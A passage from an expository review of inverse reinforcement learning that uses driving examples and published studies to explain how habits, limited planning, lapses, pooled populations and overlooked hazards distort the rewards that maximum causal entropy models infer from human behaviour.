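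Opening a better road is a weaker test of habit. In an experiment in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, people watched a character take the same route home two or eight times, then predicted whether the character would use a new shortcut. A real driver might ignore the shortcut either from habit or because they enjoy the old route.

Whether the default should count as part of what the driver wants depends on why it exists. If taking the motorway by default saves the driver the effort of deciding, that saving is real, but only while the driver chooses the route. A navigation service that chooses the route removes that effort, so it should ignore the motorway's extra 1.39. If each minute lowers the reward by 0.2, including the 1.39 would keep the driver on the motorway even when the river road was almost seven minutes faster.

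But repetition may also change what people like. Nebe and colleagues cite studies suggesting that choosing something can raise its value to the person who chose it, even if they never see the result. A driver who has come to like the motorway through years of using it has a real preference, so a model that infers one is partly right.

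## Limited planning and attention

In the maximum causal entropy model, a driver plans to the end of the trip with accurate knowledge of the roads. Even a real driver with no habits and nothing left to learn may not do this. People often plan only part of the way ahead, and they don't take everything about the roads into account.

### A short horizon is not noise

Suppose drivers must queue for 5 minutes at the slip road to join the motorway, but the rest of the trip is then 10 minutes faster than by the river road. If each minute lowers the reward by 0.2, the motorway is worse by 1 during the queue and better by 2 afterwards, so it is better by 1 overall. At temperature 1, a driver who plans the whole trip takes the motorway 73% of the time, while a driver who looks only as far as the queue takes it 27% of the time.

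More noise cannot explain the 27%, because a higher temperature moves the full planner's share towards 50% but never below it. With less noise, the short-sighted driver makes the mistake more often, taking the motorway only 12% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. Unlike noise, which spreads choices across the options, a short horizon consistently favours options whose drawbacks come late.

A model that assumes full planning can only attribute this push to the reward. If total minutes are the only feature, the model infers that the driver likes long trips. If queueing and driving are separate features, and other junctions show that a minute of driving lowers the reward by 0.2, the model infers that a minute of queueing lowers it by 0.6. A navigation service using these weights would add as much as three minutes of driving to avoid one minute of queueing, even though the driver dislikes both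 equally.

A short planning horizon also removes the bonus for actions that leave more options later. At the fork where two of the three equally good routes are to the right, a driver who considers only the next turn goes right half the time, rather than the two thirds that maximum causal entropy predicts with full planning.

### What a discount rate can and cannot imitate

Researchers often represent short-sightedness with a lower discount factor, which sometimes works. A driver who looks only one stretch ahead is equivalent to one with a discount factor of 0. Discounting can also represent a driver who stops thinking ahead at random. If the driver has a 20% chance of stopping after each stretch, they consider a delay on the second stretch 80% of the time and a delay on the third 64% of the time. On average, the driver gives delays the same weights as a discount factor of 0.8 would.

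Discounting reduces the weight on later stretches gradually and never to zero, so it cannot reproduce the planning of a driver who counts a fixed number of stretches (two or more) in full and ignores the rest. Kim and colleagues prove that no discount factor between 0 and 1 matches such a fixed horizon, even if all the weights are rescaled.

Suppose the queue for the motorway again lowers the reward by 1 on the first stretch. On one trip, the motorway then adds 1 to the reward on the second stretch, and on another it adds 2 on the third. The table shows how often each driver takes the motorway at temperature 1.

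| Driver | Makes up 1 on the second stretch | Makes up 2 on the third stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Plans the whole trip | 50% | 73% |
| Looks two stretches ahead | 50% | 27% |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 48% | 65% |
| Discount factor of 0.6 | 40% | 43% |
| Discount factor of 0.3 | 33% | 31% |

To match the driver who looks two stretches ahead, the discount factor would have to be 1 on the first trip and 0 on the second.

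Discounting can fit a driver's choices and still misrepresent what the driver wants. A low discount factor describes an impatient driver, who cares little about later minutes. A short-sighted driver may care about every minute equally but not have worked out how long the later parts of each route take. An app that displayed total travel times would change the short-sighted driver's choice but not the impatient driver's.

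### Stopping at a large loss

How far ahead people plan can also depend on what they encounter while planning. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 people move between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two keys leading to two other boxes, and each move won or lost a fixed sum. Most moves won 140 or 20 pence or lost 20 pence, but a few lost 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the participant's group. After learning the layout, people planned sequences of two to eight moves to earn as much as possible.

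The best sequence sometimes went through a large loss to reach a larger gain. In the group that could lose 140 pence, an equally good sequence always avoided the loss, so people could ignore whatever came after it without earning less. In the other two groups, ignoring what came after the loss cost them money.

Huys and colleagues compared several models of planning. In the simplest, people looked all the way ahead and expected to choose perfectly later, as in the Boltzmann-rational model. About 77% of the time, people chose the action that this model valued more highly. The fit improved when the model included a constant chance that people stop looking ahead after each move, which is equivalent to discounting. It improved again with a separate chance of stopping after large losses, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. In the best model, 40 of the 46 people were more likely to stop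 after a large loss than after other moves.

Discounting can't reproduce this pattern because it gives the same weight to all outcomes that are equally far ahead. Someone who always stops looking ahead at a loss of 100, but never at a loss of 20, will ignore a gain of 140 that follows the larger loss but count the same gain in full when it follows the smaller one.

The tendency to stop was no weaker in the groups where it cost money, so Huys and colleagues describe it as a reflex rather than a strategy that people adjust to the task. But when people in the 70-pence group had only three moves to plan, they often accepted an immediate loss to reach the gain that followed. They tended to avoid the same three moves when these came at the end of a five-move sequence.

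If people stop planning ahead when they reach a loss, a model that assumes full planning could make them appear to dislike losses. Suppose a loss of 100 leads to a gain of 140. Someone who stops at the loss values the sequence at −100 instead of +40. A full planner would value it at −100 only if the loss felt like −240. If the gain were only 20, the person who stops would still value the sequence at −100, but that full planner would value it at −220. Varying what follows the loss can therefore separate the two explanations.

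Huys and colleagues tested the rival explanation with models that let each person weigh every payoff differently. People did treat the largest losses as about 1.4 times as bad as an equal gain was good, but explaining their choices still required an extra tendency to stop planning ahead after losses. Both explanations were partly right, so inferring rewards without accounting for this stopping would probably exaggerate how much these people disliked losing money.

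### Using remembered values for the rest

A person who stops planning at some point can still estimate the value of what comes after it. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) starts from artificial systems that simulate the future up to some depth and then use values learned from past experience for the rest. According to Kim and colleagues, the 2016 experiment used three-stage choices. A weighted combination of strategies with different planning depths described people's choices better than any single strategy, and time pressure could make planning shallower.

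People who plan only a short way ahead can act just like full planners if they remember how each option usually turns out. Suppose a driver considers only the first stretch but remembers that the motorway usually saves 10 minutes after the queue. This driver takes the motorway 73% of the time, exactly as often as a driver who plans the whole trip. This may be one reason the maximum causal entropy model predicts experienced taxi drivers well, even if they don't plan to the end of every trip.

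The difference appears when circumstances change. If roadworks remove the later saving, the motorway becomes worse by 1, and a full planner who knows about the roadworks takes it only 27% of the time. The driver who relies on memory still takes it 73% of the time until the remembered value adjusts. A model that assumes full planning with correct information would account for this by adding 2 to the motorway's reward.

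Huys and colleagues observed something similar. Moving to one box lost 20 pence but usually led to the gain of 140. With at least two moves left, people sensibly moved there about 90% of the time. With only one move left, they could no longer reach the gain, and the other available move won 20 pence, but they still chose the losing move about 40% of the time. A full planner would choose it that often only with a high temperature or a preference for the box itself.

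People may plan either more or less deeply as they gain experience. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden and others, 2023), which Kim and colleagues cite, reported that players of a board game planned further ahead as they became more expert. The model in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* predicts that someone who repeats a task will search less deeply, because planning adds less information as remembered values become more accurate. Both could be right, since a board game keeps producing unfamiliar positions, whereas a commuter passes the same junctions every day. We therefore can't assume that a taxi driver plans further ahead than a newcomer, even if the taxi driver makes better choices.

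### One reward and several planning depths

Kim and colleagues tried to infer planning depth and reward together. They started from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two neural networks against each other. One learns a reward that separates people's recorded actions from simulated ones, and the other learns a policy that earns this reward. The standard version assumes softmax choices over the full horizon.

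Their model has one reward and four policies. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything beyond. Another network weights the policies according to the current state, so the model can plan far ahead in some situations and only a short distance in others without changing its reward.

They fitted it separately to each person in two computer tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to guide a figure across busy roads, and the policies had planning horizons of 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, and the planning horizons were between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds. The researchers tested the models on road layouts and traffic scenarios left out of the training data.

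The table shows the share of test steps on which each model's most likely action matched the person's, followed by the model's average log loss (lower is better).

| Model | Crossing: accuracy | Crossing: log loss | Highway: accuracy | Highway: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, full horizon | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| One depth | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| Four depths, weights fixed for each episode | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
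| Four depths, weights set by the state | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |

Moving from the standard model to a single limited depth accounts for about 6 of the 10 points gained in the crossing task, but only 2.5 of the 9 gained on the highway. These figures don't isolate the effect of depth, because Kim and colleagues did not train the single-depth model separately. They took the best-fitting of the full model's four policies, and that policy had learned its reward alongside the other three.

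The rest of the gain comes from combining policies, and part of that has little to do with adapting depth to the situation. In one highway training run, the single-depth policy reached 65.1%, a mixture that always weighted the four policies equally reached 68.8%, and a mixture with weights set by the state reached 72.0%. Equal weighting, which doesn't adapt depth to the situation, produced 3.7 of the 6.9 percentage points gained over the single policy.

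The log losses also suggest that flexibility matters. A forecaster who gave all five actions the same probability would have a log loss of 1.61. The standard model did far worse in both tasks because it was often nearly certain of the wrong action. Averaging several policies makes such extreme forecasts rarer, however the policies differ. The best test would compare this model with a similar mixture of full-horizon policies that also share a reward, but none of the comparisons does this. One baseline combined four full-horizon policies without learning a reward, but it performed so badly on the highway that Kim and colleagues draw no conclusion from it beyond the settings they tried.

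People did nothing on 79.4% of the highway test steps, so always predicting inaction would have been more accurate than every model that learned a reward.

The strongest sign that planning depth itself matters comes from running the fitted policies on the crossing task. People crossed successfully in about 52% of the test episodes, and the standard, full-horizon model's success rate was 27 percentage points higher. Using a single limited depth reduced the gap to 10 points, and the full model reduced it to 8. A shorter horizon, without any mixing of policies, reproduced many of the mistakes that people made and the standard model avoided.

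The inferred depths are harder to interpret. Near vehicles, the model gave more weight to shallow policies in the crossing task but to deep ones on the highway. Kim and colleagues show that a policy's depth doesn't affect its average assessment of an action if its estimate of later rewards is exactly right. The fitted depth therefore partly reflects how accurate those estimates are. They also note that more random choices near vehicles could look like a change in depth. On the highway, estimates of how much each person's depth shifted near a car correlated only weakly between training runs (0.17 to 0.28).

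The two depth measures correlated with questionnaire scores for anxiety and impulsivity, but this is weak evidence that they measure planning. People with more anxiety had less variable depth, but the correlation fell from −0.30 to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task scores. In simulations, a correlation of this size could also arise even if depth did not depend on the state.

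The new model made better predictions, but its reward remained close to the standard one. For the average person, the two rewards correlated at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway. When the same method was trained twice, the two resulting rewards correlated at about 0.80 to 0.85 in the crossing task and 0.83 to 0.87 on the highway. Changing the planning model therefore altered the reward only a little more than retraining did, if at all.

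This is mildly reassuring for users of the standard method, since a poor model of planning need not ruin the reward. The rewards also did not simply copy behaviour. Both favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten kinds of crossing situation, although people waited more often in six of them. However, the agreement between the methods does not show that either is right. All versions received the same fixed rewards for how an episode ended, such as penalties for collisions, which may have helped them agree. Kim and colleagues do not treat the shared reward as the true one, or as something to transfer to an environment with different rules.

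### Objects that people overlook

A person can plan to the end of a trip and still plan badly because they overlook something on the road. Suppose a shortcut saves 5 minutes, which adds 1 to the reward, but has a patch of ice that reduces the expected reward by 3 because the car might skid. At temperature 1, a driver who knows about the ice takes the shortcut 12% of the time, compared with 73% for a driver who overlooks it.

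A model that assumes the driver noticed the ice can match 73% only by giving the ice a reward of +3, which makes the driver seem to like ice, or at least not to mind the danger. This reward is exactly as large as the danger the driver overlooked, so it grows as the ice gets more dangerous.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, reverse the usual problem. They take the reward as known and infer which objects a person tends to overlook. Their model builds on a theory by Ho and others in which people plan with a simplified picture that contains only some of the objects in a scene. The probability of using a picture C is proportional to

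exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

where V(C) is the reward the person would actually earn by planning from that picture, |C| is the number of objects in it, and H(C) is a bias towards or against noticing certain kinds of object. Someone overtaking on a highway needs to think about the car ahead and a car in the passing lane. A car parked at the roadside takes effort to think about but doesn't improve the plan, so it usually stays out of the picture. The bias allows for experience. A driver from North Dakota may look for ice by default, while one from southern California may not.

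Banerjee and colleagues tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain such behaviour by simulating a driver biased against noticing ice and recording 100 trips through one small scene. Reaching the goal added 100 to the driver's reward, hitting a traffic cone subtracted 10, and hitting a parked car subtracted 100 and ended the trip. Ice had no reward of its own but made the car slip sideways 40% of the time.

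They then fitted a policy to the recorded trips, assuming the driver had noticed everything. They made this easier by supplying the true rewards for the goal, cones and cars, and estimated only the temperature, the lapse rate, the discount factor and extra rewards for driving on ice. Even so, the fitted policy was much noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The driver had crossed two ice patches between cones about equally often, but the fitted policy mostly crossed the first and largely avoided the second.

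The shortcut example suggests why: an extra reward can offset one overlooked danger, but not several of different sizes. Suppose a second shortcut also saves 5 minutes, but its ice causes an average loss of 6. The driver who overlooks ice takes each shortcut 73% of the time. With the temperature held at 1, the best single reward for ice is about +5, and the model then predicts that the driver takes the safer shortcut 95% of the time and the more dangerous one 51%. Raising both the temperature and the reward for ice brings the two predictions closer together, but it also makes the driver look erratic at junctions with no ice.

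Banerjee and colleagues chose the scene to show that this failure can happen, so we can't infer from their result how common it is. They also simulated the driver using their own theory of attention, which gave the attention-aware model an advantage over the ordinary one.

Further simulations suggest that researchers can estimate attention from behaviour when they know the reward. With 1,000 simulated drivers, the method estimated biases about ice and cones well but was less accurate for parked cars. Ignoring a parked car reduces the reward so much that the simulated drivers usually noticed it whatever their bias, so the bias had little effect on their behaviour. In more realistic traffic scenes, about 12 minutes of simulated driving were enough to estimate three biases about other vehicles.

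Neither test used human drivers, and Banerjee and colleagues leave the problem of inferring rewards and attention together to future work. Anyone who wants to learn a real driver's preferences faces this problem. If both rewards and attention are unknown, a record of trips over one icy shortcut fits a driver who overlooks the ice as well as one who enjoys it.

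## How unmodelled behaviour turns into wrong rewards

Under the maximum causal entropy model, a driver who overlooks ice seems to like it, a driver with a motorway habit seems to prefer motorways, and a newcomer trying out roads seems to have only a weak preference between them. These mistakes all arise because the model has to explain every frequency by a difference in soft values. If a driver takes the motorway on 90% of mornings, that difference has to be 2.20 at temperature 1, whatever happened on the other 10%. The model can otherwise adjust only a temperature that applies to every choice, so anything else that changes how often people do something ends up in the reward.

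### A wrong temperature

The mildest case is a temperature that is wrong by the same factor everywhere. Suppose a driver's real temperature is 2, each minute lowers the reward by 0.4, and a toll lowers it by 4. If we fit a model with the temperature set to 1, we get weights of −0.2 and −2. Both are half their true size, but a toll is still as bad as ten minutes, so the best route doesn't change. This also holds for long sequences of choices, because the policy depends only on the reward divided by the temperature.

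The scale does matter to a system that uses the reward to make random choices of its own. With halved rewards and a temperature of 1, such a system would copy the driver's carelessness, taking a road that is really better by 1 only 62% of the time instead of 73%. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the loss from getting the scale wrong, measured in reward plus entropy. The limit grows with the square of the relative error in beta, the inverse of the temperature, so it is 25 times as high for a 50% error as for a 10% error. Collecting more demonstrations does not remove the loss.

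The scale also matters when comparing people. A careful driver and a careless one may dislike tolls equally, but the careless driver's toll weight will come out smaller. If a service added up the two drivers' weights to plan a shared trip, the careful driver would have more influence. Expressing each driver's rewards in minutes solves this, because the temperature cancels when one weight is divided by another.

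### Lapses

Other errors are harder to undo because they affect some choices more than others. Suppose a driver choosing between two roads follows the softmax rule at temperature 1 on 80% of mornings and tosses a coin on the other 20%. The driver will take the worse road on at least 10% of mornings, however bad it is.

| True value gap | Trips on the better road | Inferred value gap |
|---|---|---|
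| 1 | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 86.2% | 1.83 |
| 6 | 89.8% | 2.18 |
| No limit | 90.0% | 2.20 |

Under the model, every lapse counts as a deliberate choice. Without lapses, a driver facing a reward gap of 6 would take the worse road on one morning in 400. The driver actually takes it on one morning in ten, so the estimated gap is much smaller than 6. However large the true gap is, the estimate can't exceed ln 9, or about 2.20.

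Changing the temperature doesn't help, because it multiplies both inferred gaps by the same number. They would still differ by a factor of only 1.19, while the true gaps of 3 and 6 differ by a factor of 2. The ceiling on the inferred gap also rises with the number of roads, so an overwhelming preference looks stronger at a junction with more exits. With four roads, lapses send 5% of trips down each one, so the best road can be at most 17 times as popular as any other, and the largest possible gap is ln 17, or about 2.83.

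Lapses like these never change which road looks best at a single junction, because they pull the frequencies towards an even split without reversing their order. But they can mislead someone who adds up the inferred weights to judge a new route. Suppose a queue lowers the driver's reward by 1, a toll by 3 and an icy mountain pass by 6, and the model estimates each loss from choices at a separate junction. Its estimates are 0.78, 1.83 and 2.18. In another city, one route has a toll and a queue, and an otherwise identical route has a mountain pass. The first route is better by 2, because its true loss is 4 and the second's is 6. But the estimated losses are 2.61 for the first and 2.18 for the second, so a service using these weights would send the driver over the pass.

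### People with different preferences

Fitting one model to several people's records can make them look indifferent when none of them is. If half the drivers always take the motorway and half always take the river road, the model fits the combined record by giving the two roads equal reward, even though every driver has a firm preference.

A 50% forecast is right for a driver picked at random, but useless for a driver whose past trips are known. A service that relied on it would treat the two routes as equally good for that driver. If the split were 60 to 40, the model would estimate the motorway's reward as 0.41 higher than the other route's, which is wrong for every driver and has the wrong sign for 40% of them.

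Pooling can also hide a good compromise. Suppose half the drivers value one road at 10 and a second road at 0, the other half value them the other way round, and everyone values a third road at 6. Nobody takes the third road, so the model ranks it last. But if the city can keep only one road open, and the drivers' rewards are comparable, the third road is the best choice, because its average value is 6 and the average for each of the others is 5.

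These cases suggest a rule for when an error changes which action looks best. If all the roads at a junction lead straight to the destination, the model ranks them by how often people take them. It therefore picks the wrong road only if people take a worse road more often than a better one, which can happen when a habit or blind spot affects their choices more than their true preference does. When the model is used to judge new combinations of features, the sizes of the inferred differences in reward matter as well as their order, so an error can make those judgements wrong even if it leaves every recorded ranking intact.

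### Simulated biases

Real people combine many biases, and nobody knows their true rewards. To measure the damage, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people with one known bias at a time. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Here γ is the discount factor. Each bias changes one part of the equation.

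| Part | What the simulated person does instead |
|---|---|
| The maximum | Chooses by the softmax rule |
| The probabilities P | Believes that chance events are more or less predictable than they are, or that good outcomes are more or less likely |
| The reward r | Responds less and less to larger amounts, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| The sum of present and future reward | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
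| The discount factor γ | Discounts too heavily, looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, or discounts steeply at first and less steeply later |

The researchers generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three states gave rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 possible reward functions. An observer watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the probability of each reward function. The researchers scored the observer by its log loss on the true reward function.

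Chan and colleagues found that an observer who treated a biased person as noisily rational could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and gave all 64 reward functions equal probability. Equal probabilities give a log loss of 4.16. To do worse, the observer has to become confident in the wrong answer. For example, giving the true reward function a probability of 0.1% leads to a log loss of 6.91.

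In one of their examples, a person in a small grid looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because they don't see a larger one further away. An observer assumes that the person has seen both rewards, and so concludes that the nearby one can't be much smaller. The observer becomes more confident of this each time the person walks to the nearby reward.

The observer could avoid most of the error in the inferred rewards with an imperfect model. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming noisy rationality. Mistaking heavy discounting for a fixed horizon, or the reverse, was also better than ignoring short-sightedness.

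The noisily rational model in this experiment is related to maximum causal entropy, but it values later choices by their average reward, with no bonus for entropy. The researchers also fixed its beta at 10 instead of fitting it. An observer that could lower beta might have become less confident and so done less badly. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary bias can make inference worse than useless, but the effect may differ in size for a fitted maximum causal entropy model.

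### When mistakes are informative

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person could reveal more about the reward than a perfect planner did, if the observer knew the person's exact bias and had enough data. This was true for at least one strength of every type of bias except the distorted response to gains and losses.

A perfect planner does the same thing under many different rewards. A driver who never makes mistakes takes the faster road every day, whether a minute matters a little or a lot. A driver who follows the softmax rule makes fewer mistakes when minutes matter more, so we can infer how much a minute matters from how often the driver takes the slower road. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems we can learn nothing about which of the possible rewards is the true one from a perfect planner's behaviour, but can identify it exactly from the policy of a noisily rational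 person.

They found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. Guessing at random among the four gives a log loss of 1.39. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer's log loss was 1.38, so the driving revealed almost nothing about the reward. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the log loss fell to 0.69. The short-sighted driver left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough and otherwise merged between two cars, while the other driver always merged.

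The comparison favours the biases somewhat, because the researchers picked the best strength for each one after seeing the results. It also depends on the observer knowing the bias exactly. The maximum causal entropy model also uses mistakes to infer preferences. It can measure the size of a preference only because it assumes that mistakes become rarer at a particular rate as the stakes rise, so lapses mislead it.

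### Small errors in the model

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one result suggesting that it does and another suggesting that it may not. They measure the model's error by its *divergence*, the average extra log loss from predicting the person's actions with the model instead of the person's real policy. They measure the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred reward weights and the true ones.

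The first result is that an arbitrarily small divergence can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. It applies when actions are continuous, as when a driver chooses an exact steering angle. Suppose the record contains an angle of 12.3 degrees. Hong and colleagues construct a person who is unusually likely to choose angles very close to 12.3, but only if they have one particular reward. The range of favoured angles is so narrow that it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, so the divergence is tiny. An observer who knew about this quirk would take the recorded angle as strong evidence for that reward, while an observer who uses the nearly correct model may infer a completely different one. The error is limited only by the range of rewards under consideration.

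Hong and colleagues point out that this person is contrived, since the quirk has to match the record. Their second result excludes such people by assuming *strong log-concavity*. To picture this, plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward weight. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

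so halving the divergence halves the largest possible error.

Assuming the wrong temperature is a simple example. A driver with a temperature of 2 takes a road that is better by 1 on 62% of mornings, while a model with the true reward and a temperature of 1 predicts 73%. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.028. If the possible gaps run from 0 to 1, c is about 0.059, so the squared error can be at most about 0.95. Fitting the model to the driver's choices gives a gap of 0.5 instead of 1, so the actual squared error is 0.25.

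The guarantee is weaker when c is smaller. For a choice between two roads under the softmax rule at temperature 1, the multiplier 2 / c is 8 if all the possible gaps are close to 0, but about 800 if they can be as large as 6. When one road is far better, the driver takes it almost every time and the exact size of the gap hardly affects behaviour, so a small error in the model can come with a large error in the reward.

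Some ordinary behaviour violates the assumption. If drivers lapse 20% of the time, the probability of taking the worse road levels off at 10% instead of continuing to fall, so the curve of its logarithm stops bending downwards at a gap of about 1.1 and then flattens out. Hong and colleagues give another exception, in which an action is best for both low and high values of a weight but not for values in between. For example, a right turn might lead to both a scenic coast road and a fast motorway, while a left turn leads to a compromise. Drivers who care a lot about scenery and drivers who don't care about it at all both turn right, so a right turn is evidence for two opposite rewards.

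The theorem also assumes that only one reward fits the data best. Hong and colleagues call this a strong assumption and make it to keep the question of ambiguity separate.

### The test with human players

Hong and colleagues tested their result on simulated people who discounted too heavily, misjudged how the world works or were still learning the task. In each case, a smaller divergence went with a smaller error in the inferred reward.

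They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The researchers knew the true reward because they had placed the pad, and the observer had to infer the pad's position from the play. People tended to misjudge gravity, and when the pad was off to one side, they often crashed before reaching it. An observer who assumed near-perfect play could mistake the crash site for the pad's position.

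The researchers combined the ten people's games into one policy that imitated the players. The observer's model was a mixture of this policy and near-perfect play. As the researchers gradually increased the human share, the divergence and the error in the inferred position both fell.

This result is encouraging but limited. The researchers improved the model by mixing in the right answer, so it was bound to become correct in the end. The test shows that the reward improved along the way, with no sudden large errors. A researcher studying real drivers has no such answer to mix in, and might improve one part of the model while leaving another wrong. The test also involved only one unknown number, the position of the pad, so one error had little chance to mask another.

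### What each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which mistakes an observer with unlimited data can make about how a person behaves and still be certain to infer the right reward. Their looser standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

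| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must be right | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as the best actions are the most frequent and every action has some chance | A wrong temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong temperature |
| Perfect choice | None | None |

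Skalse and Abate conclude that maximum causal entropy lies between the other two models. On the stricter standard, it does no worse than the Boltzmann-rational model. Both are robust to a temperature that depends on the person's reward, for instance because people are more careful when the outcome matters more to them, but not to one that varies from junction to junction.

The two models differ on the looser standard because the most frequent action in the maximum causal entropy model is not always the best one. If both routes on the right of the earlier fork are better than the single route on the left by 0.3, a Boltzmann-rational driver turns right 57% of the time. The maximum causal entropy model predicts a higher share because there is an extra route on the right. Fitting it to the 57% therefore makes the routes on the right appear worse by 0.39, which leads to recommending the left.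 The same error occurs for any true advantage on the right between 0 and 0.69.

The Boltzmann-rational model would still meet this standard with 20% lapses, but only on the roads where the observer recorded the driver. The mountain pass example shows why the guarantee couldn't extend to new roads.

None of the models is robust to an error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor, however small. In a longer paper from 2024, Skalse and Abate show that such an error can make the inferred reward very different from the true one, because some changes to a reward have no effect on behaviour. Suppose an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.98. Under that assumption, adding a reward of 980 for entering a certain junction and −1,000 for leaving it one step later makes no difference, because 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0, so the observer cannot rule out this addition from the data. If the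 driver's discount factor is really 0.99, the same addition is worth 980 − 990 = −10 to the driver, five times as bad as a toll worth −2.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in behaviour can lead to a very different reward. The proof relies on rewards close to zero. If one road is better by 0.01, the driver takes it 50.25% of the time, and if it is worse by 0.01, 49.75% of the time. A change of half a percentage point reverses the preference. They acknowledge that rewards this small may be unlikely. But the model measures rewards relative to the temperature, so the inferred gap could be this small for a very erratic driver even if the wrong road takes several minutes longer.

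### Why simplicity does not settle it

All these results assume that the observer starts with some model of behaviour. Without one, many pairs of reward and planner fit the same record of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest pair does not help, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

The simplicity of an explanation can be measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of a driver's behaviour has to be enough to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a plain description of what the driver does. But turning such a description into an explanation adds almost no length. One such explanation is that the driver wants nothing and simply acts this way. Another is that whatever the driver does earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the driver always takes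 the highest immediate reward. Both are close to the simplest possible explanations, but neither reveals anything useful about what the driver wants.

Preferring simpler explanations cannot rule out the perverse driver either, who hates fast roads but always chooses the option they like least, because reversing both the reward and the planning makes an explanation only slightly longer.

One gap in the argument is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Another is that Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones. Their reason is that it would have to contain a lot of detail about human biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the reversal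 does not depend on this conjecture, and it is enough on its own to show that simplicity cannot identify what people want.

To rule out such explanations, an observer needs beliefs about reasonable preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. People seem to share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The softmax rule with soft values is a very strong normative assumption.

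### How far the optimistic results go

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will lead to better rewards, while Skalse and Abate warn that even slight errors can ruin the inference. They disagree partly because they consider different sets of rewards. Skalse and Abate allow a separate reward for every step, including strange ones such as 980 for entering a junction and −1,000 for leaving it. A reward with one weight for minutes and one for tolls can't take that form. The 2023 paper notes that restricting the possible rewards can remove some of the negative results. Fitting a few sensible features is therefore safer from the worst cases than fitting a separate number for every turn, as in the richest Google Maps model, even though the separate numbers predict better.

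They also disagree about how to measure the error. Skalse and Abate object in their 2024 paper that two rewards can be close by Hong and colleagues' measure even when the best behaviour under each is very different, or far apart when it is the same. Halving every reward, for example, counts as a large error on that measure, although it doesn't change which behaviour is best. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores such rescaling, so it is more relevant to someone who wants to act on the reward. But their results describe the worst case and don't show how often anything like it happens in practice.

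A further limitation of the optimistic theorem, and one that matters more in practice, is that it depends on how well the model would predict the person if it had the true reward, which nobody can measure without knowing that reward. In the lapse example, a model with the true gap of 3 would predict that the driver takes the better road 95% of the time, but the driver takes it 86% of the time. The fitted model matches the 86% by using a gap of 1.83, so testing it on more mornings at the same junction would reveal no error. The theorem justifies trying to improve the model of behaviour, but good predictions don't show that the model has improved in the way the theorem requires.

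Researchers can get around this by studying situations where they have good reason to think they know people's reward. Nearly every experiment that has found people lapsing, exploring or planning too little did this by paying for points and assuming that people wanted the money. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though an easy one to accept. Researchers can then build the biases measured in the laboratory into a model of drivers. The simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that this could help a lot even if the model gets the strengths of the biases only roughly right, provided that drivers on the road have the same types of bias as people in the laboratory.

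## Ways to tell noise from indifference

A driver who takes the motorway on 90% of mornings may prefer it only mildly, or may prefer it strongly and sometimes daydream at the junction. Observing more mornings of the same kind would not show which is true, because both explanations predict 90%. Repeating identical choices, as Wang and Wilson did, separates random errors from consistent ones, but it does not separate errors from the effects of hidden payoffs. Researchers can also time each choice, test the driver in a task with known payoffs, change the roads, or model the driver in more detail.

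### Response times

People usually take longer to choose between options that they value almost equally. The drift-diffusion model, which Feng and colleagues used to study exploration, gives a reason. When two options are nearly equal, the evidence favours neither for long, so the total takes longer to reach the threshold for a decision. Let v be the average strength of the evidence for the better option and a the threshold, in units where the noise is 1. Then

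P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

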